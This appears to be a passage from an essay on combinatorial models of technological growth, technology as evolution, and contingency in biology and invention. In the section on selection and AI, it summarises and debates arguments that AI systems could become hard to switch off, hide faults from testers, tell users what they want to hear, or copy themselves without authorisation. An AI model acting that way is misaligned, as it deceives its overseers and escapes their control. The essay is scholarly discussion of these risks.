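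Part of the match also comes from the population figures, which Koppl and colleagues took from historical estimates. Population grew about 43-fold over the period studied. In their formula, this alone raises output about twelvefold, before any growth in capital, and most of that rise comes near the end of the period.

The published parameters also give implausible timing. Starting with 50 goods, they make the number of goods explode after about 60 steps. If a step is a year, that puts the Industrial Revolution around AD 60. Either a step represents about 30 years, which doesn't fit the 6 per cent rate of wear on capital, which looks like an annual figure, or the printed values are not the ones used to produce the graphs.

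*Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), by Mike Steel, Wim Hordijk and Kauffman himself, points out that an ordinary process without combination would produce the same curve if the rate at which new goods appear had been low for a long time and then risen over 100 to 200 years. To choose between these explanations, one would need to know how many kinds of goods existed in each century. ProSocial World (2025), which presents the TAP equation as a close match to history, concedes that nobody can know this and that it is therefore hard to tell how close the match is.

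Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Technology*, add a test on United States patents filed between 1835 and 2010. They report that the model explains the pace of change, the growing complexity of tools and patent citations. Citations are a better test than total output because they record links between particular inventions, although an inventor can cite a patent without building on it. The growth in patent numbers is weaker evidence for the model, because Bellina and colleagues found ordinary exponential growth after about 1860. That growth could fit the two-scale version if patents are still in its steady phase, but any steady record would fit it in the same way.

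The equation can also fit very different data because researchers choose which combinations to count. Bellina and colleagues counted only pairs when fitting it to world population, but combinations of every size when fitting it to their milestones. They warn that the values fitted to the milestones cannot be used for long-term prediction. Koppl and colleagues likewise said in 2018 that they were explaining the past, which is easier than predicting the future.

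### When there are too many ideas to develop

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman had already proposed that this kind of growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to turn an abundance of them into usable form.

The economist Matt Clancy gives a numerical example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. Researchers start with 100 ideas and test every new pair, at a cost of $1 million per pair. One per cent of the pairs turn out to be viable, and the rest, such as chicken ice cream, do not.

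| Ideas available | New pairs to test | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 1,871 | 1,572,075 | $1.6 trillion |
| 17,591 | 152,963,460 | $153 trillion |

Total US output in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for every round except the last. From then on, the number of untested ideas hardly matters, and progress depends on how much research people can afford. If the income from each new technology pays for a fixed amount of further research, growth becomes exponential. Clancy notes that this fits the past hundred years, when income per person grew at a steady rate.

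Weitzman's model doesn't rule out a singularity. Steady growth requires the share of viable combinations to stay constant, and nothing guarantees that it will. Growth can stop if good combinations become harder to find, or accelerate without limit if they become easier to find.

All of this counts ideas regardless of how good they are. In the TAP equation, the light bulb and a new flavour of crisps each add one to the total. Koppl and colleagues count only goods that add value, but a good that adds a little counts as much as one that adds a lot. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), Charles Jones instead gives each combination a productivity drawn from a probability distribution, so progress means finding a better combination than the current best.

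If the productivity of combinations follows a normal distribution centred on zero, better combinations soon become very rare. Clancy calculates that a researcher needs about two tries to beat a productivity of 0, six to beat 1 and more than three million to beat 5. The best result from all the combinations of *n* ingredients is roughly proportional to the square root of *n*, so doubling it takes four times as many ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the best productivity does too, at about half the rate, so productivity can grow at a steady rate even while the number of combinations explodes.

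Jones and Weitzman explain the same steady growth, but their explanations have different implications for the future. In Jones's model, people can sort through the possible combinations without using resources, and spend them only on the promising ones. If sorting used resources too, progress would slow, because the number of combinations needed to find an improvement would grow faster than any realistic research budget. Clancy also describes a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, in which researchers gradually lose the ability to search a growing stock of ideas, and progress slows but never stops. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl think artificial intelligence could help for a while, but that there would eventually be too many combinations for any computer to search.

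### When old inventions drop out of use

The TAP equation removes obsolete items at a constant rate, whatever their age. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) instead assumes that an invention becomes less likely to contribute to new ones as later inventions accumulate. If each new invention combines *k* earlier ones and γ measures how fast inventions age, the number of inventions, *N*, grows at a rate proportional to *N*^(*k*(1 − γ)). *N* becomes infinite at a finite date only if *k*(1 − γ) is greater than 1.

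When two inventions combine and nothing ages, the rate of invention is proportional to *N*² and growth is hyperbolic. If the ageing parameter γ is 0.5, growth is exponential. If γ is 0.6, *N* eventually grows as the fifth power of time, slower than any exponential. Even very old inventions keep some chance of contributing in this version, so ageing has to be fairly strong to prevent explosive growth.

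In another version, an invention's chance of contributing halves each time a fixed number of newer ones appear, about 350,000 in Solé and colleagues' example. Eventually, old inventions drop out as fast as new ones arrive, so the usable stock stops growing and the total number of inventions rises at a constant rate. But early on, when few inventions are old, growth looks hyperbolic. Someone who fitted a curve to this period would predict a date for a singularity that never comes, which is the opposite mistake from the one in the two-scale example.

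Solé and colleagues also fitted the version without ageing to the latest part of the United States patent record, and the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2027. It implies that the total number of patents should have more than quadrupled between the end of 2010 and the middle of 2024, but patent numbers, which run consecutively, rose only from about 7.9 million to 12 million. No single rule fits the earlier record either, since they found roughly exponential growth during the industrial revolution and slower growth from then until the 1990s. They acknowledged that choosing which years to use was hard, partly because the patent office had changed its policies, and said that fitting data was not their main aim.

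Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, adds resources that invention uses up and that renew over time. In his simulations, with a renewal rate of 0.2, production takes off suddenly and then levels off. At 0.1, it repeatedly rises and falls as resources run out and recover. At 0.075, it surges briefly and then collapses. The rates are made up rather than estimated from a real economy, but the simulations show that a sudden takeoff can lead to very different outcomes.

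### How many things, but not which

All these models predict quantities, not kinds of things. The TAP equation can predict that there will be 127 items, but not whether one of them is a bicycle. Nor can anyone tell from a success rate of 1 in 100 which combination will succeed. The equation may therefore explain acceleration and a threshold, but it can't show that people are unable to foresee the direction of technology.

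The number of combinations might still make foresight harder. Clancy points out that 266 ideas have about 10⁸⁰ possible combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could check them all in advance. But inventors don't either. Clancy quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations do not even occur to an inventor. Forecasters who know a field well could likewise ignore most combinations, and they might predict that something will replace the candle without knowing how it will work. Kauffman separately argues that nobody can list an object's possible uses in advance, but that does not follow from the equation.

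## How far technology evolves as living things do

The combination models cover the number of inventions but not what those inventions are. Biological evolution produced eyes, wings and brains without anyone planning them. If technology develops in the same way, engineers could understand every step they take and still not foresee where the steps lead. How well the comparison holds depends on where the two processes differ.

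### From Butler's lever to Arthur's jet engine

Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He later used the material in his novel *Erewhon*, according to Osborne, in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. Butler traced all machinery back to the lever, much as a biologist might trace animals back to a common ancestor. He compared the lever with the engines of the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the time, and concluded that machines had advanced with "gigantic strides" while animals and plants changed slowly. He thought watches might drive clocks to extinction, and that people would end up serving machines as horses and dogs serve people. But he didn't measure how fast machines had advanced, so his claim about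 speed was only an impression.

Lem's *Summa Technologiae* (1964) has a chapter on the "two evolutions", biological and technological. Lem observed that in both, new forms start out looking like old ones. The first amphibians resembled fish, and the first cars resembled carriages without the horse. Joanna Zylinska, his English translator, explains in *Evolution is not all that* (2013) that Lem saw biological evolution as a planless series of jumps, full of false starts and blind alleys. Lem called biological evolution an amoral process, "which cannot be said of technological evolution" (quoted in Antikythera's *Existential Technologies*). *Indecision and Splendid Excess* (2013) argues that Lem never settled how closely technology resembles biology, and counts this as a strength of his book. But it also makes the comparison hard to test, because Lem didn't commit to a claim that could be proved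 wrong.

The historian George Basalla argued in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) that technological change is continuous, with every artefact descending from earlier artefacts or from natural objects. Barbed wire, for example, imitated the thorny hedges that American farmers already used to keep cattle in. The economist W. Brian Arthur replied in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that small modifications cannot explain machines that work on a new principle. The designers of the jet engine combined compressors, turbines and other existing parts, as in the combination models, rather than gradually altering a piston engine.

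Basalla and Arthur agree that new technologies come from old ones. On Basalla's account, the best guide to the next engine is the present one, but on Arthur's, a forecaster also has to watch parts and discoveries in fields that have nothing to do with engines yet.

### Checking the conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, stress that these are minimal conditions, which a process can meet to different degrees. The table applies the three conditions to three kinds of technology.

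| | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammers | Heads and handles differ | Smiths copy earlier hammers | Smiths copy some patterns more often |
| A firm's web browser | Versions differ in speed and features | New versions reuse old code | Popular designs lead to more versions and imitations |
| A family of AI models | Models differ in design, training data and abilities | Successors reuse parts, data or methods | Developers build on some models and abandon others |

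Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not specify who does the copying, so a hammer can meet them, though only with a smith's help. A virus also evolves even though it can't reproduce without a host cell. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human intervention. But depending on people to replicate does not prevent selection, although it does affect who controls the result.

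One example, web browsers, comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023). Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated the market, but it became slow and incompatible with many websites, and users left. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022 and built its replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as its rival, Chrome. This looks like selection, except that Microsoft's browser line survived by adopting its competitor's technology.

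How fast AI models appear to evolve depends on what counts as an individual. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each finished model as an organism that reproduces when developers train it further for a special purpose, train another model to imitate it or build its successor. In this view, training a single model corresponds to the growth of an embryo. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead compares training to a strong, highly directed form of selection. A company may produce only a few generations in several years if each finished model counts as one, but millions if each adjustment during training does. A claim that AI evolves a million times faster than animals is therefore unclear without a definition of a generation.

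Meeting the conditions also leaves open how much of the change selection causes. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that Darwin's logic applies outside biology, divides the change in the average of a trait into two parts:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of successors each design has, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a design and its successors. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much designs with more successors tend to have more of the trait. E is an average over the old designs.

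Suppose one kettle boils a litre of water in 2 minutes and another takes 4. Engineers base three new designs on the fast kettle and one on the slow kettle. If all four are exact copies, the average boiling time falls from 3 minutes to 2.5, entirely through selection. If the engineers also take half a minute off every new design, the average falls to 2 minutes, with selection and design contributing equally. The equation holds whatever the numbers are, but it cannot be used to predict which kettles people will copy or whether AI systems will become dangerous.

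### What changes when people do the designing

The most important difference is that designers look ahead. Natural selection can't preserve a harmful change for the sake of a later benefit, whereas an engineer can put up with a bad prototype for years. Boudry and Friederich point out that aircraft improved partly by trial and error and partly because engineers understood aerodynamics. Such understanding saves time by ruling out designs that would fail before anyone builds them. Forecasters can also ask what designers are trying to achieve, though the answer is poorer evidence about the uses other people will find for the product.

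Useful traits also pass between unrelated lineages. Bacteria exchange genes this way, and plants and animals occasionally do, but in technology it is routine. A bicycle maker can borrow an alloy from aircraft instead of developing its own. This speeds up change, because each improvement needs inventing only once, but someone who studies only bicycles won't see the alloy coming.

Another difference is that people pass on what they learn. A blacksmith's children do not inherit his strong arms, but his apprentices can learn his improved way of hardening steel. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says AI could likewise inherit acquired traits, and could improve by design instead of depending on useful mutations.

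*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare the speed of selection, inherited learning and deliberate search. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, such as wet or dry, and only individuals prepared for that state reproduce. If four generations in five are wet, a lineage that prepares everyone for wet conditions dies out in the first dry generation. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run prepares 80 per cent of its members for wet conditions and 20 per cent for dry. A lineage that prepares half for each typically has a growth factor per generation about 18 per cent smaller than that.

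Selection can spread the better mix only if some lineage already has it. The formula implies that if that lineage starts as one individual in a million, it typically needs about 72 generations to catch up with the half-and-half lineage, or about 108 if it starts as one in a billion. A lineage that learns from the environment and passes on what it has learned doesn't have to wait for the right mix to spread. If its members also try several variants and keep the best, it adapts faster still, provided learning is effective enough. More variants always help in the model, but on hard problems the gain approaches a limit.

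This argument is good on speed but poor on direction, because the model treats behaviour as a single proportion whose best value never changes, so nothing new can appear. Lo and Zhao also derive the ranking from assumptions about learning rather than measuring it in real systems.

Finally, people choose which technologies get copied. Their preferences give forecasters evidence they lack when predicting how wild animals will evolve, and a company can copy a successful product as soon as it appears. But no single person chooses for a whole market, so millions of buyers can together favour a product whose effects none of them would have chosen, such as a video app that keeps them awake.

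### How fast artefacts and animals change

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Charles Perreault (2012) tested whether technology changes faster than living things. He collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts, mostly from North America, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots and window glass. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals.

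The darwin is a unit for how fast size changes. A rate in darwins is the change in the natural logarithm of size, divided by the time in millions of years. If arrowheads lengthen from 100 to 110 millimetres, the rate is about 9,500 darwins when the change takes ten years and about 95 when it takes a thousand.

Measured rates of change depend strongly on the time between measurements. If the length of arrowheads fluctuates between 100 and 110 millimetres, two measurements ten years apart may show rapid change, but two measurements a thousand years apart can't differ by more than 10 millimetres, so the measured rate must be low. Archaeologists usually have longer gaps between finds from older periods. Change can therefore seem to speed up towards the present even if its real pace was constant, so a fair test has to compare rates over equal intervals.

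Perreault did this by fitting a line to each set of rates:

| Interval | Animals (darwins) | Artefacts (darwins) | Artefacts relative to animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1.0 |
| One year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 5.7 |

Over a thousand years, the typical animal dimension changes by about 6 per cent and the typical artefact dimension by about 42 per cent. Artefacts also changed faster when Perreault measured change per generation, taking 20 years as a human generation. Butler claimed that machines change faster than animals, and he seems to have been right, at least about artefacts such as pots and arrowheads.

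The data do not show that this change speeds up. On the logarithmic scale, artefacts accumulate only about 16 times as much change in a thousand years as in one year, because many changes slow down or reverse. Animals accumulate only about four times as much over the same span, so the gap between artefacts and animals widens.

Perreault thought his sample might miss the fastest cultural changes because he used only cases that seemed continuous. He did this because when pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether potters changed their methods or new people moved in. Average rates also don't show how uneven change is. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes long periods in which tools hardly changed, separated by sudden bursts of change, with smaller bursts inside the quiet periods.

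Modern technology can change much faster. If the density of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the distance between them shrinks by about 29 per cent in that time, a rate of roughly 173,000 darwins. Perreault's line gives about 2,100 darwins for artefacts over fifty years, so the distance between transistors shrinks about 80 times faster. But chips are a hand-picked extreme, and a fair comparison would need a sample of modern products that includes ordinary ones such as spoons and door handles.

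All these figures measure rate. They could tell us that arrowheads grew shorter over several centuries, but not that guns would replace bows.

### Whether selection could defeat the makers' intentions

Hendrycks argues that selection could give AI systems traits that nobody wants. Companies and armies compete, so they adopt the systems that perform best. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will sometimes do better. Competitors copy it, and careful developers lose influence. Systems that are hard to switch off also tend to stay in use. Hendrycks calls this behaviour selfish because it spreads the system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it to.

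His historical evidence is that deep learning, in which programs learn from examples or practice, replaced programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep learning won out because it performs better on a wider range of tasks, although its decisions are harder to inspect. This shows that competition can spread an unwanted property, but a program that is hard to inspect is not necessarily selfish.

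If Hendrycks is right, people can partly foresee the direction of AI. His prediction is broad, since he expects certain traits whatever designs future systems use, and he compares his argument to how people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity. His argument therefore supports the fear that people will lose control, but counts against the claim that they can't anticipate where technology is going.

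Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of selection, which includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for selection in the wild. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and it produced many docile animals because owners killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. A company that chooses which AI model to develop further is in a similar position to those owners. Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean that people control reproduction, not that the result is safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

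Boudry accepts in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection can work in computers, and he and Friederich agree that AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision could become very dangerous. But they reject the inference that competition between companies will produce selfish machines.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly separate "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. But they worry about breeding too, arguing in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that testers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which can leave rare failures undetected. For example, if a system fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. A million users with one task each would encounter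 about ten failures between them.

A system that understands the selection criteria might also hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the hiding does not explain how selection would make it selfish. Their reasoning is sound, but deception could instead emerge from training, a possibility that Müller and colleagues credit to Boudry himself. Testers who reject only the systems whose faults they notice may then keep the ones that hide their faults best.

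Breeding can also go wrong without any deception. In Lo and Zhao's model, a system that judges its own variants by a mistaken standard steadily improves on that standard, and it reaches the wrong result sooner if it tries more variants. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly. Hendrycks gives the example of AI systems that earn approval by telling users what they want to hear. Dog breeders made a comparable mistake when they selected for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

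Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Selection also requires that the copies differ and pass on differences that affect their spread. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses multiply without the variation that evolution needs. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable limits to show when a system has become too able to evolve. One could count unauthorized copies and check whether changes in them persist in later copies.

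### Which inferences carry over

Although technology and living things evolve differently, new technologies, like living things, resemble their predecessors. Forecasters can therefore reasonably use existing products as a starting point for predicting next year's, but the resemblance helps less when designers adopt a new principle.

Extinction is less final in technology than in biology. Electric cars were common in American cities around 1900, almost disappeared, and came back a century later with better batteries. People can revive a design from drawings or an old machine in a museum, so forecasters should be slower to declare a technology extinct than biologists are to declare a species extinct.

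Evolution does not necessarily produce superior forms even among living things, so Butler was wrong to infer from it that machines will rise above people. Boudry and Friederich note that many early predictions of this kind assumed that evolution drives life towards greater perfection. But selection favours whatever reproduces well in its surroundings, and parasites often do so by losing organs their ancestors had. A machine that replaces another may likewise be simpler or less capable, but cheaper.

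In technology, as in living things, copying favours the traits that get something copied, whatever its makers hoped. This is true of breeding as well as natural selection. A forecaster should therefore look at what buyers reward and testers measure, as well as what designers say they want.

Engineers do not choose their changes at random, so technology need not be as unpredictable as random mutation. Even with random mutations, biological evolution is not wholly unpredictable, because selection may lead different lineages to similar results. Biologists have tested this possibility by rerunning evolution from the same starting point.

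## Whether evolution repeats itself when rerun

If evolution produced much the same results every time it ran, people could in principle predict its direction, even though nobody plans it. Its direction is unpredictable only to the extent that it depends on chance events in its history. Biologists call this dependence "contingency" and the opposite pattern, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions, "convergence".

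### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's drop of water

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that came afterwards and letting it run again. He expected a completely different outcome. In a passage quoted in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, he doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again even in a million replays.

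Gould's main example was the Burgess Shale, a fossil deposit in western Canada about 508 million years old. It contains animals such as *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a claw on the end of a trunk. Most of these forms died out, and the traditional explanation is that they were inferior. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* explains that Gould thought the survivors might simply have been lucky when unpredictable catastrophes struck. He thought one survivor, a small swimming animal called *Pikaia*, was close to the ancestry of vertebrates. If it had died out, there might have been no fish and no people. Researchers have since identified many of the strangest Burgess animals as relatives of living groups, so fewer body plans disappeared than Gould believed, but this does not show whether the survivors were lucky.

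People disagree about whether evolution repeats itself partly because "contingent" has two meanings. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that a contingent event can be one that is unlikely and hard to predict, or one that depends on an earlier event and is quite likely once that has happened. An asteroid strike is an example of the first kind, and the electric railway is an example of the second. The electric railway needed railways and electric motors, but anyone who had seen both could have guessed that it was coming.

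Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist who also studied the Burgess Shale, reached the opposite conclusion from Gould. He compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the ocean, according to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*. He reasoned that living things face a limited set of problems with a limited number of engineering solutions. The standard example is the camera eye, which evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, adds that bacteria and archaea, two very distantly related groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved a rotating tail that drives them through water. Members of both groups also adapted separately to very salty and very hot places.

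Even these examples differ in detail. Vertebrates have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, but octopuses don't, because their nerve fibres run behind it. The bacterial tail runs on a flow of charged particles across the cell membrane, while the archaeal one runs on ATP, the cell's chemical fuel. A list of convergences also leaves out traits that evolved only once, such as the ability to build radios.

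In his doctoral dissertation, Zachary Blount discusses another possible explanation for convergence among close relatives. Their shared history may have ruled out most of the alternatives before the lineages separated, in which case the repetition is itself a result of contingency. On four Caribbean islands, anole lizards independently evolved much the same set of body types, each suited to a particular way of life. Day geckos spread across Indian Ocean islands with similar conditions but evolved a noticeably different set. Someone who had studied only the anoles would probably have overestimated the islands' influence.

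Timing can be contingent even when the outcome is likely. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) gives the example of bryozoans, a group of colonial sea animals. In this group, a hard shield and a water-filled sac could evolve only after certain spines had evolved. The two features took another 22 and 33 million years to appear, but then evolved several times.

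### Twelve populations of bacteria

Nobody can rerun the Cambrian period, but researchers can rerun evolution in bacteria, which reproduce quickly and survive freezing. In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. The populations were genetically identical except for a harmless marker in half of them. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold before the sugar runs out. This takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. The populations never mix, and the temperature and food stay the same. Every 500 generations, researchers freeze a sample of each population so they can revive the ancestors and compare them with their descendants.

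The experiment therefore allows two kinds of rerun. Researchers can compare twelve populations that began at the same point, and they can restart any of them from frozen samples.

The twelve populations evolved in strikingly similar ways. Blount reports that every population became fitter than the ancestor, quickly at first and then more slowly. Fitness here means how fast the evolved bacteria multiply when competing with their ancestor in the same flask. All twelve also evolved larger cells, started growing sooner after each transfer and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. At least three genes changed in every population, although most genes did not change in any.

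Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, found that the bacteria's fitness over 50,000 generations followed a power law, a curve that keeps rising but ever more slowly. By the end, the bacteria grew on average about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor. The rate of improvement in these flasks was fairly predictable, and it slowed rather than accelerating as the conjecture describes. However, the food never changed, so the bacteria had few new opportunities.

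The similarity was weaker at finer levels. When the same gene changed in several populations, the mutations were usually at different places in it. After 2,000 generations, the populations also differed about a hundred times more in how well they grew on maltose and lactose than on glucose, the sugar they had been living on. Selection had kept the populations similar in the traits it favored, while other traits diverged. If technology works the same way, forecasters should be better at predicting the properties buyers pay for than the side effects.

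### The population that learned to eat citrate

The flasks also contain citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of glucose, because the researchers used a recipe from about 1950 designed for a different kind of experiment. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it cannot bring the citrate into the cell. Before this experiment, scientists had reported only one spontaneous mutant that could feed on citrate in those conditions.

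In January 2003, one of the twelve flasks turned unusually cloudy. The researchers suspected contamination, so they threw the population away and restarted it from a frozen sample. In April it turned cloudy again, and tests showed that the bacteria were eating citrate. The first weak citrate eaters had appeared shortly before generation 31,500. The population grew several-fold after generation 33,000, once stronger ones had evolved.

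Citrate use may have taken so long to evolve because it needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any flask. Or it may have needed earlier mutations that made the final one possible or more likely. In a rerun, bacteria from early and late samples should have the same chance of evolving citrate use if the first explanation is right, while later samples should have a better chance if the second is right.

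Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this with three sets of reruns from frozen samples of that population:

- The first set repeated the original daily routine with 72 populations, and four evolved citrate use.
- In the second, the researchers put large numbers of cells on plates where only citrate eaters could form colonies. Five of 340 cultures produced them.
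- The third was a larger version of the second, and 8 of 2,800 cultures succeeded.

None of the 17 successes came from the original ancestor or from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. No citrate eaters appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, so the mutation, if it was possible at all in the ancestor, had a rate below about one in 2.8 trillion cells, with 95 per cent confidence. The rate was higher in later bacteria, though still very low. At least one earlier mutation must therefore have raised it, and Blount's later analysis suggests at least two did.

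The final step reused a gene that *E. coli* already had for bringing in citrate, which normally stays off when oxygen is present. In the successful population, an accidental duplication placed a copy of this gene next to a switch that is on in oxygen. Further copies then strengthened the effect. The reruns produced the same ability through different mutations. Researchers examined the DNA of 14 citrate eaters from the reruns. Eight had duplicated a stretch containing the gene, though the stretches started and ended at different points, and six had a piece of mobile DNA inserted near it.

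Leon, D'Alton and colleagues noted that only one of the twelve populations had evolved citrate use after 30 years. Their 2018 paper, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argues that the lineage had to keep its potential to adapt until competition subsided. So a useful mutation can be available and still lose out for years to improvements that are easier to evolve.

Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde dispute how much history mattered. Their group grew *E. coli* under conditions that strongly favoured citrate eaters and obtained dozens of them, some within about 100 generations. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), they accept that no further citrate eaters have arisen in Lenski's flasks but question whether this shows contingency in Gould's sense. Their experiment shows that the long wait depended on Lenski's conditions as well as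 on the bacteria's past, but it doesn't explain why late samples did better than early ones when Blount and colleagues treated both the same way. A forecaster who knew that citrate would be the main food could have predicted citrate eaters with some confidence, whereas in Lenski's flasks the best forecast for any one population would have been that none would evolve.

### From repetition to prediction

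Blount, Lenski and Jonathan Losos (2018) reviewed laboratory reruns and comparisons of wild species in *Contingency and Determinism in Evolution*. Populations that start from the same point often change in parallel, especially in overall performance. Closely related lineages repeat each other surprisingly often, but different outcomes become more likely the longer they have been separate. The three biologists also said that it is hard to measure how common convergence is in nature, despite many striking examples.

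How much evolution repeats itself also depends on the level of description. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, finds that individual mutations are unpredictable but that a kind of predictability can emerge at higher levels over long periods. Different animals, plants and yeasts have often evolved similar traits through separate mutations in the same genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* similarly reports that the evolutionary history of viruses affected their genes but not their observable traits.

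Recent studies examine when evolution repeats itself. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a 2026 study of fishes in extreme environments, attributes the degree of convergence in their gene activity to ecological conditions. In *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, a 2025 study of *E. coli*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues conclude that evolutionary history can limit how far bacteria diversify.

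Influenza allows a more direct test of prediction, because the World Health Organization has to choose vaccine strains months before each flu season. In *Predicting Evolution from the Shape of Genealogical Trees*, Richard Neher, Colin Russell and Boris Shraiman (2014) looked for strains whose close relatives had recently multiplied, assuming these were the fittest. On past data for H3N2 influenza, their method gave informative predictions in 16 of 19 years and came close to the best possible choice in about 30 per cent of cases.

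In *Influenza Vaccine Strain Selection with an AI-Based Evolutionary and Antigenicity Model*, Wenxian Shi and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to choose flu vaccine strains. Their model combined a forecast of which strains would spread with a prediction of how well each vaccine would work against them. Over ten past seasons, its choices scored better than the WHO's in nine for H3N2, and at least as well in six for H1N1. This is a good result, but the researchers, unlike the WHO, already had the later data used to score the choices.

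The success may also owe less to foresight than it seems. In *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues (2021) found that the best predictor of whether a mutation would take over was how common it already was. If 30 per cent of viruses carry a mutation, it has roughly a 30 per cent chance of taking over, and having spread quickly so far hardly raises that chance. They found that Neher and colleagues' method still picks useful strains because it favours typical ones, which tend to resemble the next season's viruses. All these methods also choose among strains that already exist, so they could not have been used to predict in 1988 that one of Lenski's flasks would turn cloudy.

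### Inventions made more than once

Nobody can rerun the Industrial Revolution, so the nearest substitute is to look at inventions that several people made independently. Such an invention would probably have appeared without any one of them. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including the steamboat, with five claimants, and the electric railway, with six. They asked, in a passage quoted by Kelly (2010), "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

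According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, but people cannot know it in advance. If so, simultaneous invention is evidence against contingency, but it doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the result. The second claim seems too strong for the electric railway, whose inventors must have foreseen it at least briefly. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton added the condition that enough investigators must be paying attention to the problem.

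The American law professor Mark Lemley (2011) makes a stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, published in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2012. He argues that almost every significant technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. He says this happens partly because new demand attracts many inventors at once, and a cheaper or better component, such as a battery, makes the same products possible for all of them. Most inventions are also small steps from earlier ones, and only certain designs are physically possible. In his view, inventions made by only one person often came from accidents or experimental errors.

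Howells and Katznelson (2011) say in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* that Lemley has his facts wrong on Edison, the Wright brothers and Watt, among others. Lemley (2011) answered in *Lemley Responds* that inventors build on one another's work while racing each other. That may be a good argument about patents, but it weakens the comparison with Lenski's flasks, because such inventors are not independent reruns.

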